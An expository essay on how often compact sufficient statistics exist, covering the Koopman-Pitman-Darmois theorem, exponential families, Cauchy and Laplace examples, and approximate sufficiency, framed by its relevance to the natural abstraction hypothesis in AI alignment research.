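# How often compact summary variables exist, and what that means for natural abstractions

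## Compact summaries, shared latents and the natural abstraction hypothesis

A compact summary is a function of some data that is much smaller than the data and keeps all or nearly all of the information relevant to a stated question. An engineer who wants to know how hard a gas will push on a piston uses the gas's temperature, volume and quantity, and ignores the positions of the molecules. Statisticians have had a theory of such summaries since the 1920s. A classical result, the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois (KPD) theorem, shows that for repeated independent measurements, under regularity conditions, exact summaries of fixed size exist only for a special class of models called the exponential families. Yet scientists seem to find good small summaries routinely.

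How common compact summaries are has become an active question in AI research because of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth proposed. The hypothesis is that what matters at a distance can be summarized compactly, and that a wide range of minds come to use the same summaries.

### Sufficient statistics

Suppose an instrument takes a million readings of some quantity, and the readings scatter in a bell curve (a normal distribution) whose mean μ and variance σ² nobody knows. Anyone who wants to estimate μ and σ² can add up the readings, add up their squares, and delete the million readings. Wentworth, in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, opens with this kind of example and points out that the summary has two dimensions however many readings come in. The reason lies in the probability density of n independent readings:

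p(x₁, …, xₙ | μ, σ²) = (2πσ²)^(−n/2) · exp( −(Σxᵢ² − 2μΣxᵢ + nμ²) / 2σ² )

The likelihood depends on the readings only through Σxᵢ and Σxᵢ². Two laboratories with different readings but the same n, two sums and prior beliefs must therefore draw the same conclusions about μ and σ².

The two sums are a sufficient statistic: a function of the data that carries as much information about the unknown parameter as the whole data set does. Ronald Fisher noticed the property in 1920 and named it in 1922, according to Shalizi's notebook page *Sufficient Statistics* (2025). There are two standard ways to make it precise. One goes through the posterior, meaning the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to the possible parameter values after seeing the data. A statistic T is sufficient for the parameter θ when, whatever the reasoner believed beforehand,

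P(θ | x) = P(θ | T(x))

The factorisation criterion does the same job without mentioning beliefs. T is sufficient exactly when the density splits into two factors,

p(x | θ) = g(T(x), θ) · h(x)

where g depends on the data only through T, and h does not involve θ at all. When someone compares two candidate values of θ, h cancels. Kempthorne (2016), in *Sufficiency*, a set of lecture notes, works through the case of a coin with unknown bias θ. Any particular sequence of n flips with t heads has probability θᵗ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵗ, so the number of heads is sufficient. Seven heads in ten flips can fall in 120 different orders, and all 120 are equally likely whatever the bias is, which is why the order has no bearing on it.

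A sufficient statistic need not be small, since the complete data set is always sufficient. The useful notion is the minimal sufficient statistic, which can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. For the coin, the full sequence and the pair "heads in the first half, heads in the second half" are both sufficient, but the total is minimal and can be computed from either. Minimal sufficient statistics are unique up to relabelling. For instance, the two sums from the normal example can be converted into the pair "sample mean, sample variance" and back if n is known.

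Wentworth notes that the posterior itself, as a function of θ, is always available in principle as a summary. It is minimal because it can be computed from any sufficient statistic. The size of the smallest exact summary is therefore the number of values needed to specify the posterior.

For an exponential family that number stays fixed. These are the models whose density has the form

p(x | θ) = h(x) · exp( η(θ)·T(x) − A(θ) )

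where η(θ) and T(x) are lists of some fixed length k, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add", and A(θ) makes the total probability come to one. The normal distribution fits, with T(x) = (x, x²) and η = (μ/σ², −1/2σ²). Multiplying the densities of n independent readings adds their exponents, so the readings enter through ΣT(xᵢ), which is k numbers for any n.

A summary is sufficient only relative to a model. The mean and variance suffice if the readings are normally distributed, but they can't be used to check whether the readings are normal, as the blog post *Sufficient statistic paradox* (2020) notes in a footnote. A physicist who kept only those two numbers and later suspects a different distribution cannot test the suspicion. Two observers who start from different models may each have a summary that is sufficient under their own model but be unable to reconstruct the other's summary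 from it.

### Information in bits, and latents

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X with probabilities p(x) it is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x)

in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit; a flip that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X | Y) is the average entropy left in X once Y is known. If a witness reports a fair flip correctly nine times in ten, the report carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the flip.

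These quantities measure how far a statistic is from being sufficient. Given a prior on θ, a statistic T is sufficient when I(θ; T(X)) equals I(θ; X). Otherwise, the difference I(θ; X) − I(θ; T(X)) is the information about θ that T loses.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads three times in four or one that lands heads one time in four, and someone flips it twice. The two flips together carry 0.33 bits about which kind of coin it is, and the number of heads carries the same 0.33 bits. If there is room to store only one yes-or-no answer, the most it can keep is 0.23 bits. Two questions reach that maximum, "were both flips heads?" and "was there at least one head?", and knowing the answer to one does not always settle the other. So the minimal summary that loses nothing is unique here, but when limited space forces some loss, there are two equally good summaries.

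A latent is an unobserved variable in a model that helps explain the observed ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the example of a die's bias. People see only the rolls, but the rolls are independent given the bias, so the bias accounts for everything they have in common. Unlike a statistic, which is computed from data, a latent is part of the model used to think about the data. In practice, though, a statistic can estimate a latent closely, as the tally of faces does for the bias after several thousand rolls.

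### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A steel gear contains an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but one number, the angle through which the gear has turned, is enough to predict what another gear at the far end of the gearbox will do. The vibrations make no predictable difference that far away, because noise in the parts between the two gears obscures their effects. In slides for a talk on abstraction, Wentworth generalises from cases like this one, claiming that people can divide the world into chunks so that the information relevant far from a chunk is low-dimensional compared with the chunk itself.

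Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: most physical systems allow such summaries (abstractability), a wide variety of biological and artificial minds learn approximately the same ones (convergence), and these are the concepts people already use in ordinary thought and language (human compatibility). Wentworth treats abstractability and human compatibility as empirical questions, and hopes theorems will settle a good part of convergence.

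Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Physics might permit small summaries everywhere, but each learner might find different ones. Artificial systems might share concepts with each other that no human has. The hypothesis is also surely more plausible for some concepts than for others. The concept of a tree depends mostly on trees, whereas people's idea of justice may depend on inherited social instincts that another kind of mind would have no reason to share.

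AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, care about the answer because people's intentions are about trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever about atoms. If a capable AI's model of the world contains a variable that matches the human concept of a tree, engineers can hope to find that variable, read it, and refer to it when they specify a goal. Without the hypothesis, they have no such assurance. Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures, a difficulty that Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine. An AI could therefore forecast everything a person can and still contain nothing that corresponds to "tree".

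Wentworth and Lorell think that, in practice, different agents' concepts largely converge by default. Their evidence includes how few examples a baby needs to learn a word. They add a mathematical condition on a latent, which they call naturality, that guarantees one agent can translate another's concepts into its own.

### Why it matters how common compact summaries are

If compact summaries are rare, there may be nothing small for minds to converge on. A mind with limited memory would still have to discard most of its data, but what it kept would depend on its purposes and hardware, so a differently built mind would keep something else. If summaries are common but not unique, minds can all compress well and still end up with different concepts, like two observers of the twice-flipped coin who can each store only one bit. The hypothesis therefore requires the world to have summaries that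 are both small and unique.

*Sufficient statistic paradox* quotes a 1988 passage in which the statistician Persi Diaconis presents the worry about rarity as a paradox. Statistics is useful only if it can reduce large amounts of data to a few numbers that people can interpret, but the KPD theorem suggests that this is impossible unless nature follows highly specialised laws that nobody believes in. Diaconis saw two ways out, because the theorem doesn't cover summaries that grow with the data or summaries that keep approximately all of the information.

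Wentworth instead argues in the slides that low-dimensional summaries have to exist "pretty often" for science to work the way it does. That seems right, but we can't use it to estimate how often they exist. Scientists make progress where a handful of variables is enough, and they tend to avoid other systems or make slow progress on them, as in much of social science. Their successes are therefore a poor sample of systems in general.

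The essay *KPD is a weak obstruction* considers a reasoner with limited memory, who soon runs out of room to store every observation but can store a mean and a variance in the same space however long the record grows. It argues that the theorem's assumption of independent samples is stricter than compression requires, and instead assumes that inferences don't depend on the order of the data. This allows a wider range of models, but order-independence alone doesn't make a summary small. To get compression, the essay also assumes that only a limited number of averages matter, and the question at issue is whether this is true of real systems.

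Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Very few of all possible probability distributions have exact fixed-size summaries. But the systems that people and machines encounter are not a random sample of those possibilities, and physics may make distributions with such summaries, or distributions close to them, more common among these systems.

### Exact or approximate, dimensions or bits, one observer or several

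If the bell curve is changed even slightly, the two sums are in general no longer exactly sufficient, though with a few dozen readings, a person who kept only the sums would lose almost no information. So a proof that exact summaries are rare leaves open whether good approximate ones are rare too. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting cases of their own shared latents are usually approximate. If approximate summaries are accepted, every claim needs a figure for the error, and a loss that is harmless for one purpose can make the summary useless for another.

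Size is ambiguous as well. The KPD theorem counts dimensions, meaning how many real numbers a summary contains. On its own this count means very little, because a single real number can hold any amount of data. For example, a million readings can be turned into one long decimal, with nothing lost, by writing the first digit of every reading, then the second digit of every reading, and so on. A reader raised this objection to Wentworth's post, and Wentworth replied that the theorem there assumes smoothness. Hipp (1974), in *Sufficient Statistics and Exponential Families*, uses an assumption of this kind: the summary must be locally Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the readings changes the result by at most a proportionate amount. This excludes the digit encoding. Hipp shows that, for distributions on the real line with a density that is positive almost everywhere, a locally Lipschitz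 function that reduces two or more readings to one real number can be sufficient only if the family is exponential.

Counting bits instead of dimensions avoids the trick, and bits are what a mind with finite memory runs out of. The two counts can rank summaries differently. The number of heads in a million coin flips has one dimension but takes about 20 bits to write down, plus one more each time the number of flips doubles. The answers to fifteen yes-or-no questions have fifteen dimensions but need only 15 bits.

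Finally, a summary can be sufficient for one observer without being shared by another. Suppose one person watches a series of coin flips to learn the coin's bias, while a second suspects that the flipper is making heads and tails alternate. The first person needs only the head count. The second has to track how often the result switched, which the head count does not determine. In his notebook, Shalizi makes a related distinction between sufficiency for a parameter and sufficiency for prediction, where the summary has to forecast future observations as accurately as the whole past would. Even two observers who ask the same question and agree on every forecast may store different information. If one keeps only the head count and the other keeps the entire sequence, only the second can work out what the other has stored.

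## Repeated independent measurements: why exact summaries of fixed size require an exponential family

An exponential family has an exact summary of fixed size because the exponents of independent readings add together. The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois (KPD) theorem is the converse, which says that under certain conditions no other family has one.

Suppose n readings are independent and all come from the same distribution, with density p(x | θ). The lecture notes *Exponential families* (2003) give a version of the theorem which, for readings that are single real numbers, has these further conditions:

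- The readings fall in one unbroken interval, the same for every θ, and the density is positive everywhere in it.
- The density is continuous in x and has a bounded, continuous derivative, except perhaps at finitely many points.
- The summary T consists of k real numbers, varies continuously with the readings, and is sufficient.
- There are more readings than numbers in the summary: k < n.

The family must then be exponential, with at most k terms in the exponent. These conditions need to hold for only one sample size. For example, if a continuous function reduces two readings to one number without loss, the family is exponential, and one number is also enough for a million readings.

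Ronald Fisher came close to the theorem in 1934. According to Führer (2019), *Exponentielle Familien, Suffizienz und das Theorem von Darmois-Koopman-Pitman*, a thesis on the original papers, Fisher derived the form the likelihood has to take but attached no special importance to it. Georges Darmois stated the theorem without proof in 1935, in a note of under two pages. Koopman (1936), *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, gave a rigorous proof, apparently without knowing of Darmois's note. E. J. G. Pitman published a less rigorous derivation the same year. Koopman assumed that the density is analytic (a power series represents it near every point), and later authors weakened this assumption. The 2003 notes credit the version above to Lawrence Brown (1964), with earlier work by Evgenii Dynkin.

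### The proof

Assume for simplicity that the density has a derivative everywhere. Pick a reference value θ₀ and write

φ_θ(x) = log p(x | θ) − log p(x | θ₀)

for the log-likelihood ratio of a single reading. For independent readings these ratios add. By the factorisation criterion, the factor h cancels when two parameter values are compared, so sufficiency means that

φ_θ(x₁) + … + φ_θ(xₙ) = F_θ(T(x₁, …, xₙ))

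for some function F_θ. The left side is a sum with one term per reading, and the right side depends on only k numbers. The proof shows that this is possible only if the functions φ_θ are closely related to each other.

**Step 1.** If we fix all but k + 1 of the readings, the equation still holds for the remaining ones, so it is enough to consider n = k + 1.

**Step 2.** Let θ₁, …, θₖ₊₁ be any k + 1 parameter values, and let φⱼ be the log-likelihood ratio for θⱼ. The sums φⱼ(x₁) + … + φⱼ(xₖ₊₁), one for each j, define a map G from k + 1 readings to k + 1 numbers. The derivative matrix of G has entry φ′ⱼ(xᵢ) in row j and column i, since xᵢ appears in only one term of each sum.

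**Step 3.** This matrix has rank at most k. If T and the functions F are differentiable, then by the chain rule the matrix is the product of a (k + 1) × k matrix and a k × (k + 1) matrix, which can't have rank above k. If T is only continuous, suppose the matrix had full rank at some point. Then G would be one-to-one near that point by the inverse function theorem, and so would T, because G depends on the readings only through T. But no continuous map from a (k + 1)-dimensional region into k dimensions is one-to-one. So the determinant is zero for every choice of readings and parameter values.

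**Step 4.** Among all square matrices of this kind, take the largest one with a nonzero determinant. It has r rows, with r ≤ k. Keep its parameter values θ₁, …, θᵣ and its readings, and add one more parameter value θ and one more reading x, both arbitrary. The enlarged determinant is zero. Expanding it along the column that belongs to x gives

a₁(θ)·φ′₁(x) + … + aᵣ(θ)·φ′ᵣ(x) + D·φ′_θ(x) = 0

where D is the nonzero determinant and the coefficients a₁, …, aᵣ don't depend on x. Dividing by D shows that every φ′_θ is a combination of the same r functions:

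φ′_θ(x) = η₁(θ)·φ′₁(x) + … + ηᵣ(θ)·φ′ᵣ(x)

**Step 5.** Integrate over x. The constant of integration can depend on θ but not on x; call it −A(θ). Then

p(x | θ) = p(x | θ₀) · exp( η₁(θ)·φ₁(x) + … + ηᵣ(θ)·φᵣ(x) − A(θ) )

This is an exponential family with h(x) = p(x | θ₀). The summary consists of the log-likelihood ratios of r particular parameter values against the reference value θ₀, each summed over the readings.

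Koopman's proof also depends on the rank of this matrix. Koopman writes out the case of two parameters and three readings and, as Führer recounts, goes through the possible ranks 0, 1 and 2 in turn. When the summary is a single number, the problem reduces to an equation of the form g(x₁) + g(x₂) = h(f(x₁, x₂)). Denny (1970), in *Cauchy's Equation and Sufficient Statistics on Arcwise Connected Spaces*, shows that solving this equation in a general setting is equivalent to the one-parameter theorem. The simplest related equation is Cauchy's, g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y), whose continuous solutions are the straight lines through the origin.

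### Normal, Cauchy, Laplace and mixture models

The proof also supplies a test: work out φ′_θ for many values of θ and count how many dimensions these functions span.

For normal readings with unknown mean μ and variance σ², and the standard normal distribution as reference, the result is

φ′(x) = μ/σ² + (1 − 1/σ²)·x

which is a straight line in x. All straight lines are combinations of two functions, the constant 1 and x, so the dimension is two. Integrating them gives x and x², whose sums over the readings are the familiar summary. The coefficients of these sums in the exponent are the natural parameters η₁ = μ/σ² and η₂ = −1/(2σ²), and Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, writes the posterior in terms of them:

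posterior(η) ∝ prior(η) · exp( η₁·Σxᵢ + η₂·Σxᵢ² − n·A(η) )

A new reading changes only the two sums and n.

The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails. With unknown centre θ, its density is 1/(π(1 + (x − θ)²)), and with θ₀ = 0 the test gives

φ′_θ(x) = 2x/(1 + x²) − 2(x − θ)/(1 + (x − θ)²)

The second term is a curve centred on θ. No finite combination of such curves centred elsewhere reproduces it, so every new value of θ adds a dimension to the space they span, and no continuous summary of fixed size is exact. The smallest exact summary is the whole sample in sorted order. As a function of θ, the likelihood is one over the product of the factors 1 + (θ − xⱼ)², up to a constant factor. That product is a polynomial of degree 2n whose complex roots are xⱼ ± √−1. Two samples give proportional likelihoods only if their polynomials have the same roots, which means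 they contain the same readings, possibly in a different order. Good approximate summaries of Cauchy samples do exist, as the next section explains.

For the Laplace distribution, with density ½·exp(−|x − θ|), the log-likelihood is −Σ|xⱼ − θ| plus a constant. Plotted against θ, it consists of straight pieces with a kink at every reading. The kinks reveal the sorted sample, so again no smaller summary is exact. The best single estimate of θ is the median, but the median alone doesn't determine how quickly the likelihood falls off on either side. If the centre is known to be zero and only the spread is unknown, the single number Σ|xⱼ| is sufficient. Whether a short summary exists therefore depends on how the density changes with the parameter, not just on the density's shape.

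A mixture shows how little it takes to lose a short summary. Suppose a laboratory receives specimens from two suppliers. Measurements on the first supplier's specimens follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and measurements on the second's follow one with mean 3 and variance 1. The only unknown is the share w of specimens that come from the first supplier. If each specimen has a label with the supplier's name, the number of specimens from the first supplier is sufficient. If the labels are missing, each measurement contributes a factor

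w·f(xⱼ) + (1 − w)·g(xⱼ)

where f and g are the two normal densities. The product is a polynomial in w, and its roots determine the ratio f(xⱼ)/g(xⱼ) for every measurement. Here each ratio comes from only one value of x, so the likelihood again determines the whole sorted sample. Without the labels, an exact summary needs n numbers where one would have done.

There seems to be little middle ground between summaries of k numbers and summaries of n. Denny (1969), in *Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on the Dimension of Sufficient Statistics*, cites a result of Dynkin's for densities with continuous derivatives: if any sufficient statistic discards more than the order of the sample, the family is exponential. The conclusion applies only locally, because densities can have the exponential form on part of the range and another shape elsewhere, and readings from the exponential part can then be pooled.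 Denny also shows that the result fails for densities that are only Lipschitz and may have corners.

### Ranges that move or have gaps

Trains leave a station exactly every θ minutes, and a passenger who doesn't know θ arrives at random times. The waits are uniformly distributed between 0 and θ. After n waits, the likelihood is 1/θⁿ for every θ above the longest wait and zero for every θ below it. So the longest wait is a sufficient statistic, and it is a single number for any n, although the uniform family is not exponential. The theorem doesn't apply because the range of possible waits depends on θ. The proof fails at its first line, where log p(x | θ) is minus infinity for any x above θ.

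Pitman studied such cases in the 1936 paper. By Führer's account, the smallest or the largest reading can be sufficient if one end of the range depends on the parameter, and the two together can be sufficient if both ends do. In mixed cases, where the density also has an exponential form, the summary can consist of the smallest reading and a sum. An exponential family cut off at fixed points is still an exponential family, since only the normalising constant changes. This is true, for example, of normal distributions restricted to readings between 0 and 10.

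The exception requires the distribution of recorded waits to have perfectly sharp edges. If the passenger's watch has small, normally distributed errors, every recorded wait is possible under every θ, and the density is smooth and positive everywhere. The theorem then applies, and because the family is not exponential, the longest wait is no longer sufficient. If the watch is very accurate, keeping only the longest wait may still lose little information.

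The range of possible readings must also have no gaps. *Exponential families* gives an example in which readings fall either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. One parameter is the probability of the lower interval, and the other determines how readings are distributed within each interval. For two readings, the sum x₁ + x₂ is sufficient for both parameters. A sum below 2 means that both readings were low, a sum between 2 and 4 means one of each, and a sum above 4 means that both were high. The sum therefore determines the number of low readings as well as the total. The family is still exponential, but its exponent has two terms, whereas the theorem, if it applied, would allow only one. With more intervals, spaced further apart, one number can replace arbitrarily many summary statistics.

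### Packing many numbers into one

Continuity excludes the digit trick from the previous section, which stores any amount of data in one long decimal, but continuity alone does not exclude every trick of this kind. The 2003 notes cite another result of Denny's, from 1964, that for any m there is a continuous function that maps m real numbers to one and is one-to-one outside a set of volume zero. Probability theory normally ignores such sets, so this function would count as a continuous, one-dimensional sufficient statistic for every model with a density, even though it does not compress the data.

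Either of two conditions closes the gap. The version of Brown's theorem in *Exponential families* requires the sufficiency equation to hold at every point of the sample space, which Denny's function can't satisfy outside exponential families. Hipp instead requires the summary to be Lipschitz, which limits how fast it may change.

Both conditions are reasonable for real measurements. If someone packs ten six-digit readings into one number and wants to recover them later, that number has to be stored to sixty digits, which saves no memory. A smooth summary such as a sum can be rounded, and a small rounding error causes only a small error in the total.

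### Discrete data

If a reading can take only finitely many values, counting how often each value occurred gives an exact summary of fixed size for every model. With m possible values, m − 1 counts are enough when the number of readings n is known, because the last count follows from the others. Consistent with this, *Divergences Induced by the Cumulant and Partition Functions of Exponential Families* lists the distributions on a finite set of values among the exponential families.

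This applies even to the Cauchy model once a digital instrument has rounded the readings. A 16-bit instrument has 65,536 possible outputs, so 65,535 counts are an exact summary of a million readings, or of a billion. A 32-bit instrument has more than four billion possible outputs, so for a million readings most of the counts are zero, and listing the nonzero ones amounts to listing the sorted sample. An exact summary of fixed size always exists when the data can take only finitely many values, so the useful question is whether k is small compared with n.

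Readings that can be any whole number are harder to handle. There are no derivatives to take, and counting dimensions doesn't help, since two whole numbers a and b can always be packed into the single whole number 2ᵃ·3ᵇ. *An extension of the Pitman–Koopman Theorem* (1960) replaces derivatives with finite changes in the data, and has to assume that certain equations can be solved. Denny (1972), in *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families*, proves a theorem that doesn't rely on dimensions but assumes that every value has positive probability under every θ. It shows that if the family is not exponential, there is an infinite set of values on which compression fails. Whenever all n readings belong to that set, any sufficient statistic determines all of them up to order. Packing the readings into one number is consistent with this result because it keeps all of them.

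### Random processes and power-law families

Führer describes a 1963 extension by Edward Barankin and Ashok Maitra in which each reading can have its own density, as long as all the densities share the same unknown parameters.

Similar summaries exist for random processes observed over time. Take a particle that drifts at an unknown speed μ while random noise of known strength jostles it. Its steps over equal time intervals are independent and identically distributed, so the theorem applies to them directly. With noise of unit strength, the likelihood ratio of drift μ against no drift, after a time t, is

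exp( μ·Xₜ − μ²t/2 )

where Xₜ is the total displacement. The start and the end of the path are therefore sufficient, and the route in between is irrelevant. If instead a force pulls the particle back towards zero at an unknown rate θ, the likelihood ratio against no force is

exp( −θ·∫X dX − (θ²/2)·∫X² dt )

Two integrals along the path summarise an observation of any length, although there is only one unknown. The theorem for independent readings doesn't cover this particle, because its successive steps depend on each other. Wentworth's theorems for networks, which come later, deal with dependent variables more generally.

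A different kind of extension changes what "sufficient" means. Statisticians sometimes estimate parameters by maximising a function other than the ordinary likelihood, often to give outliers less weight. In *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem*, Gayen and Kumar (2022) call a summary sufficient with respect to such a function if it contains everything about the data that affects the maximum. For two of these functions, they determine which families have a fixed-size summary that is sufficient in this sense, and find power-law versions of the exponential families.

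Their leading example is a Student distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, whose density is proportional to

[1 + (x − μ)²/(3σ²)]⁻²

Under the ordinary likelihood, an exact summary must keep the entire sample. One of the alternative functions depends on the data only through the sum of p(xᵢ)^(α−1), where the statistician chooses α. With α = 1/2, each term is p(xᵢ)^(−1/2), which changes the power −2 in the density to 1. Each term is then quadratic in xᵢ, so the method needs only Σxᵢ and Σxᵢ².

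The two sums are not enough to compute the posterior, so this method is not an exception to the KPD theorem. Its estimate of μ is the sample mean, which has variance 3σ²/n under this distribution, while the best estimates from the full sample have variance of about 1.5σ²/n when n is large. Someone who keeps only the two sums therefore needs about twice as many readings to estimate μ with the same precision.

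Changing the method of estimation can also make a sufficient summary insufficient. Suppose each observation is the number of heads in two flips of a biased coin. The total number of heads is sufficient in the ordinary sense. Gayen and Kumar show that it is not sufficient for a statistician who maximises the so-called Cauchy-Schwarz likelihood, because the estimate then depends on at least two of the three frequencies of zero, one and two heads. Two people with the same data and model can therefore need different summaries if they use different methods of estimation.

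### How rare exponential families are

Exponential families are rare among smooth models. For a summary of k numbers, the determinant in the proof has to be zero for every choice of k + 1 readings and k + 1 parameter values, and a very small change to the model can break this condition. For example, normal readings with unknown mean μ and variance 1 have an exact summary of one number. If one reading in a thousand, nobody knows which, instead comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance 9, the density barely changes, but the smallest exact summary becomes the whole sorted sample.

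Symmetry restricts the possible families further. In many problems, it should not matter where an experimenter puts the zero of the scale or which unit they use, so it is natural to want a summary that shifts or stretches along with the data. The statistician Pfanzagl studied families formed by shifting or stretching a single distribution. Under some regularity conditions, essentially only two kinds have a continuous one-number summary that transforms in step with the data: normal distributions with unknown mean, and gamma distributions with unknown scale. The gamma distributions include the usual model for the waiting time until a random event.

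Yet exponential families are common in textbooks, partly because people choose models that are easy to work with. They include the normal, Poisson, gamma and beta distributions, as well as the distribution of coin flips. *A Review*, a survey of how statisticians construct distributions, lists their advantages, which include small sufficient statistics and priors that keep the same mathematical form after updating. They are also the maximum-entropy distributions when certain averages are fixed. That is a good reason to choose one if those averages are all anybody knows, but it is weaker evidence about how the data were generated.

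Statisticians have favoured exponential families in developing their theory. Führer quotes Pfanzagl's later judgement that important parts of the exact theory from 1940 to 1960 apply only to these families, and that even there they depend on "accidental features of the model". Counting textbook models would therefore overstate how often real systems have exact summaries.

A sum of many small independent effects is approximately normal under broad conditions, so convenience is not the only reason to assume a normal distribution. But such sums are usually not exactly normal, and approximate normality does not guarantee an exact summary of fixed size.

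## Cauchy samples and unknown densities: approximate and growing summaries

When one normal reading in a thousand comes from a wider distribution, as in the previous section's example, an exact summary has to keep the whole sorted sample. But the ordinary average estimates the mean with 99.6% of the best achievable precision (one over the variance of the estimate). In a large sample, keeping only the best estimate of the mean loses about 0.3% of the information in a single reading. With a million readings, an exact summary therefore stores a million numbers instead of one for almost no extra information.

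### Why one estimate is nearly enough

Small losses like this are typical of models with a fixed number of parameters because of a property called local asymptotic normality. Ley and Verdebout's *Local asymptotic normality directional data* traces this property to a 1960 paper by Lucien Le Cam.

Let θ₀ be the true parameter. After n readings, a good estimate is typically off by an amount of order 1/√n, so the values still in contention have the form θ₀ + h/√n for moderate h. Write s(x) for the first derivative of log p(x | θ) with respect to θ, taken at θ₀, and s′(x) for the second. Expanding the log-likelihood around θ₀ gives

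log p(x₁, …, xₙ | θ₀ + h/√n) − log p(x₁, …, xₙ | θ₀) ≈ h · (1/√n)Σs(xᵢ) + (h²/2) · (1/n)Σs′(xᵢ)

The last factor is an average over many readings, so by the law of large numbers it is close to a constant, −I, for almost every sample. The number I is the Fisher information, the expected square of s(x). Writing Δ for (1/√n)Σs(xᵢ), we are left with

h·Δ − h²·I/2

Only Δ still depends on the data. This expression is exactly the log-likelihood ratio for a single normal reading with an unknown mean. With d parameters, Δ becomes a list of d numbers. Near the true parameter values, the model therefore behaves like a normal model with d unknown means, which is an exponential family even if the original model is not.

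The argument requires a regular model. Roughly, this means that the density changes smoothly with the parameter, the range of possible readings does not depend on the parameter, and the Fisher information I is positive and finite.

*The statistical work of Lucien Le Cam* (van der Vaart, 2002) reviews deficiency, Le Cam's measure of how good an approximate summary is. Imagine a forger who must produce a fake data set using only the summary and random numbers, without knowing θ. If the summary is the number of heads in ten coin flips, the forger can put that many heads in a random order, and the fakes will have exactly the right distribution whatever the coin's bias. This works for any sufficient statistic. For other summaries, deficiency is the distance between the distribution of the best fakes and that of real data, at the worst value of θ. A summary is asymptotically sufficient if this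 distance shrinks to zero as n grows. In regular models, the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that gives the data the highest probability, has this property among parameter values near the true one.

How large n has to be depends on the model. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, consider readings between 0 and 2π with density proportional to exp(−sin αx), where the only unknown, α, may lie anywhere up to some large limit. With few readings, a very large α often fits better than the true one, because a fast enough wave can put a crest near almost every reading. The best estimate is then far from the true α, and the expansion above is useless. Enough data fix this, but the number of readings needed grows without bound as the limit on α is raised.

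### The centre of a Cauchy sample

The Cauchy distribution with unknown centre θ has no exact summary smaller than the sorted sample. Its Fisher information is 1/2 per reading, so the best achievable variance in a large sample of n readings is 2/n. Imperial College London's worked exercise *Efficient Inference for the Cauchy Distribution* compares some short summaries with this limit.

The mean of any number of Cauchy readings is as widely scattered as a single reading, so averaging them gains nothing. The median is much better. Its variance for n readings is about π²/(4n), or 2.47/n, so its precision is 8/π², or 81%, of the best possible. A median of 1,000 readings is as precise as the best estimate from 811. According to *Order Statistics Estimators of the Location of the Cauchy Distribution* (1966), averaging roughly the middle quarter of the sorted readings removes about 36% of the median's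 shortfall, which brings the precision to about 88%.

One correction to the median M closes the rest of the gap:

θ* = M + (4/n) · Σ (xᵢ − M) / (1 + (xᵢ − M)²)

A reading one unit from M contributes most to the sum, and a reading a thousand units away contributes almost nothing, so outliers have little effect. The variance of θ* is 2/n in large samples.

As written, the formula requires a second pass through the data, but an observer with little memory can avoid that. Out of a million readings, they store the first 10,000, compute their median, and then delete those readings. For each later reading, they add one term to a running sum. The early median is typically off by about 0.016, and the correction removes almost all of that error. At the end, they have three numbers (the early median, the sum and the count) and have lost only about 1% of the attainable precision, mainly because they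 used the first 10,000 readings only for the median.

Even the plain median keeps nearly all the information about the centre. If the centre is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 units, a million readings carry about 14.1 bits about it, and their median carries 13.9. The loss of 0.15 bits stays the same as the number of readings grows.

The Cauchy distribution belongs to a class of heavy-tailed families, none of which has an exact summary of fixed size. *Asymptotics of the maximum likelihood estimator of the location parameter* (2025) treats this class, whose densities are proportional to (1 + (x − θ)²)^(−m), with m = 1 giving the Cauchy. The maximum likelihood estimate of θ has a limiting variance of (m + 1)/(m(2m − 1)n), the smallest that the Fisher information allows.

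### What the best estimate leaves out

Asymptotic sufficiency allows the loss to grow with n, as long as it becomes negligible in proportion to the whole. For smooth models, a stronger statement is possible. Efron (1975), in *Defining the Curvature of a Statistical Problem*, treats a one-parameter exponential family as a straight line through the space of all distributions and measures how sharply other families bend. The curvature γ is zero for exponential families. In the notation used above,

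γ² = [ Var(s′) − Cov(s, s′)² / Var(s) ] / I²

The numerator is the part of the variation in s′ that s doesn't predict. In a large sample, keeping only the maximum likelihood estimate loses as much Fisher information as γ² readings contain.

For the Cauchy centre, the mean of s′² is 7/8 and the square of the mean of s′ is 1/4, so Var(s′) = 5/8. The covariance is zero by symmetry. Dividing 5/8 by I² = 1/4 gives γ² = 5/2. The estimate therefore loses two and a half readings' worth of information, whether the sample contains a thousand readings or a billion. The median loses 189 readings' worth for every thousand in the sample.

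The missing information is how reliable the estimate is. The likelihoods of two Cauchy samples can peak at the same place but differ in sharpness. With 1,000 readings, the sharpness (minus the second derivative of the log-likelihood at the peak) averages 500 and varies between samples with a standard deviation of 25. The appropriate standard error is 0.0459 when the sharpness is 475 and 0.0436 when it is 525. Someone who kept only the location of the peak would quote 0.0447 in both cases. With 20 readings the differences are proportionally much larger, and storing the sharpness too makes the error bars more accurate.

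Amari (1982), in *Differential Geometry of Curved Exponential Families*, separates the information loss into one term due to the model's curvature and another due to the choice of estimator. The second term is zero for the maximum likelihood estimate, so no other efficient estimate loses less at this level of accuracy. Amari also identifies extra statistics that recover the remaining loss, so a small, fixed set of numbers can come closer to sufficiency than the estimate alone.

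Corners in the density make the loss larger. For the Laplace distribution, whose best single estimate is the median, the information lost grows like 1.6√n readings. That is about 160 readings out of 10,000 and 1,600 out of a million, and the fraction lost still shrinks to zero as n grows.

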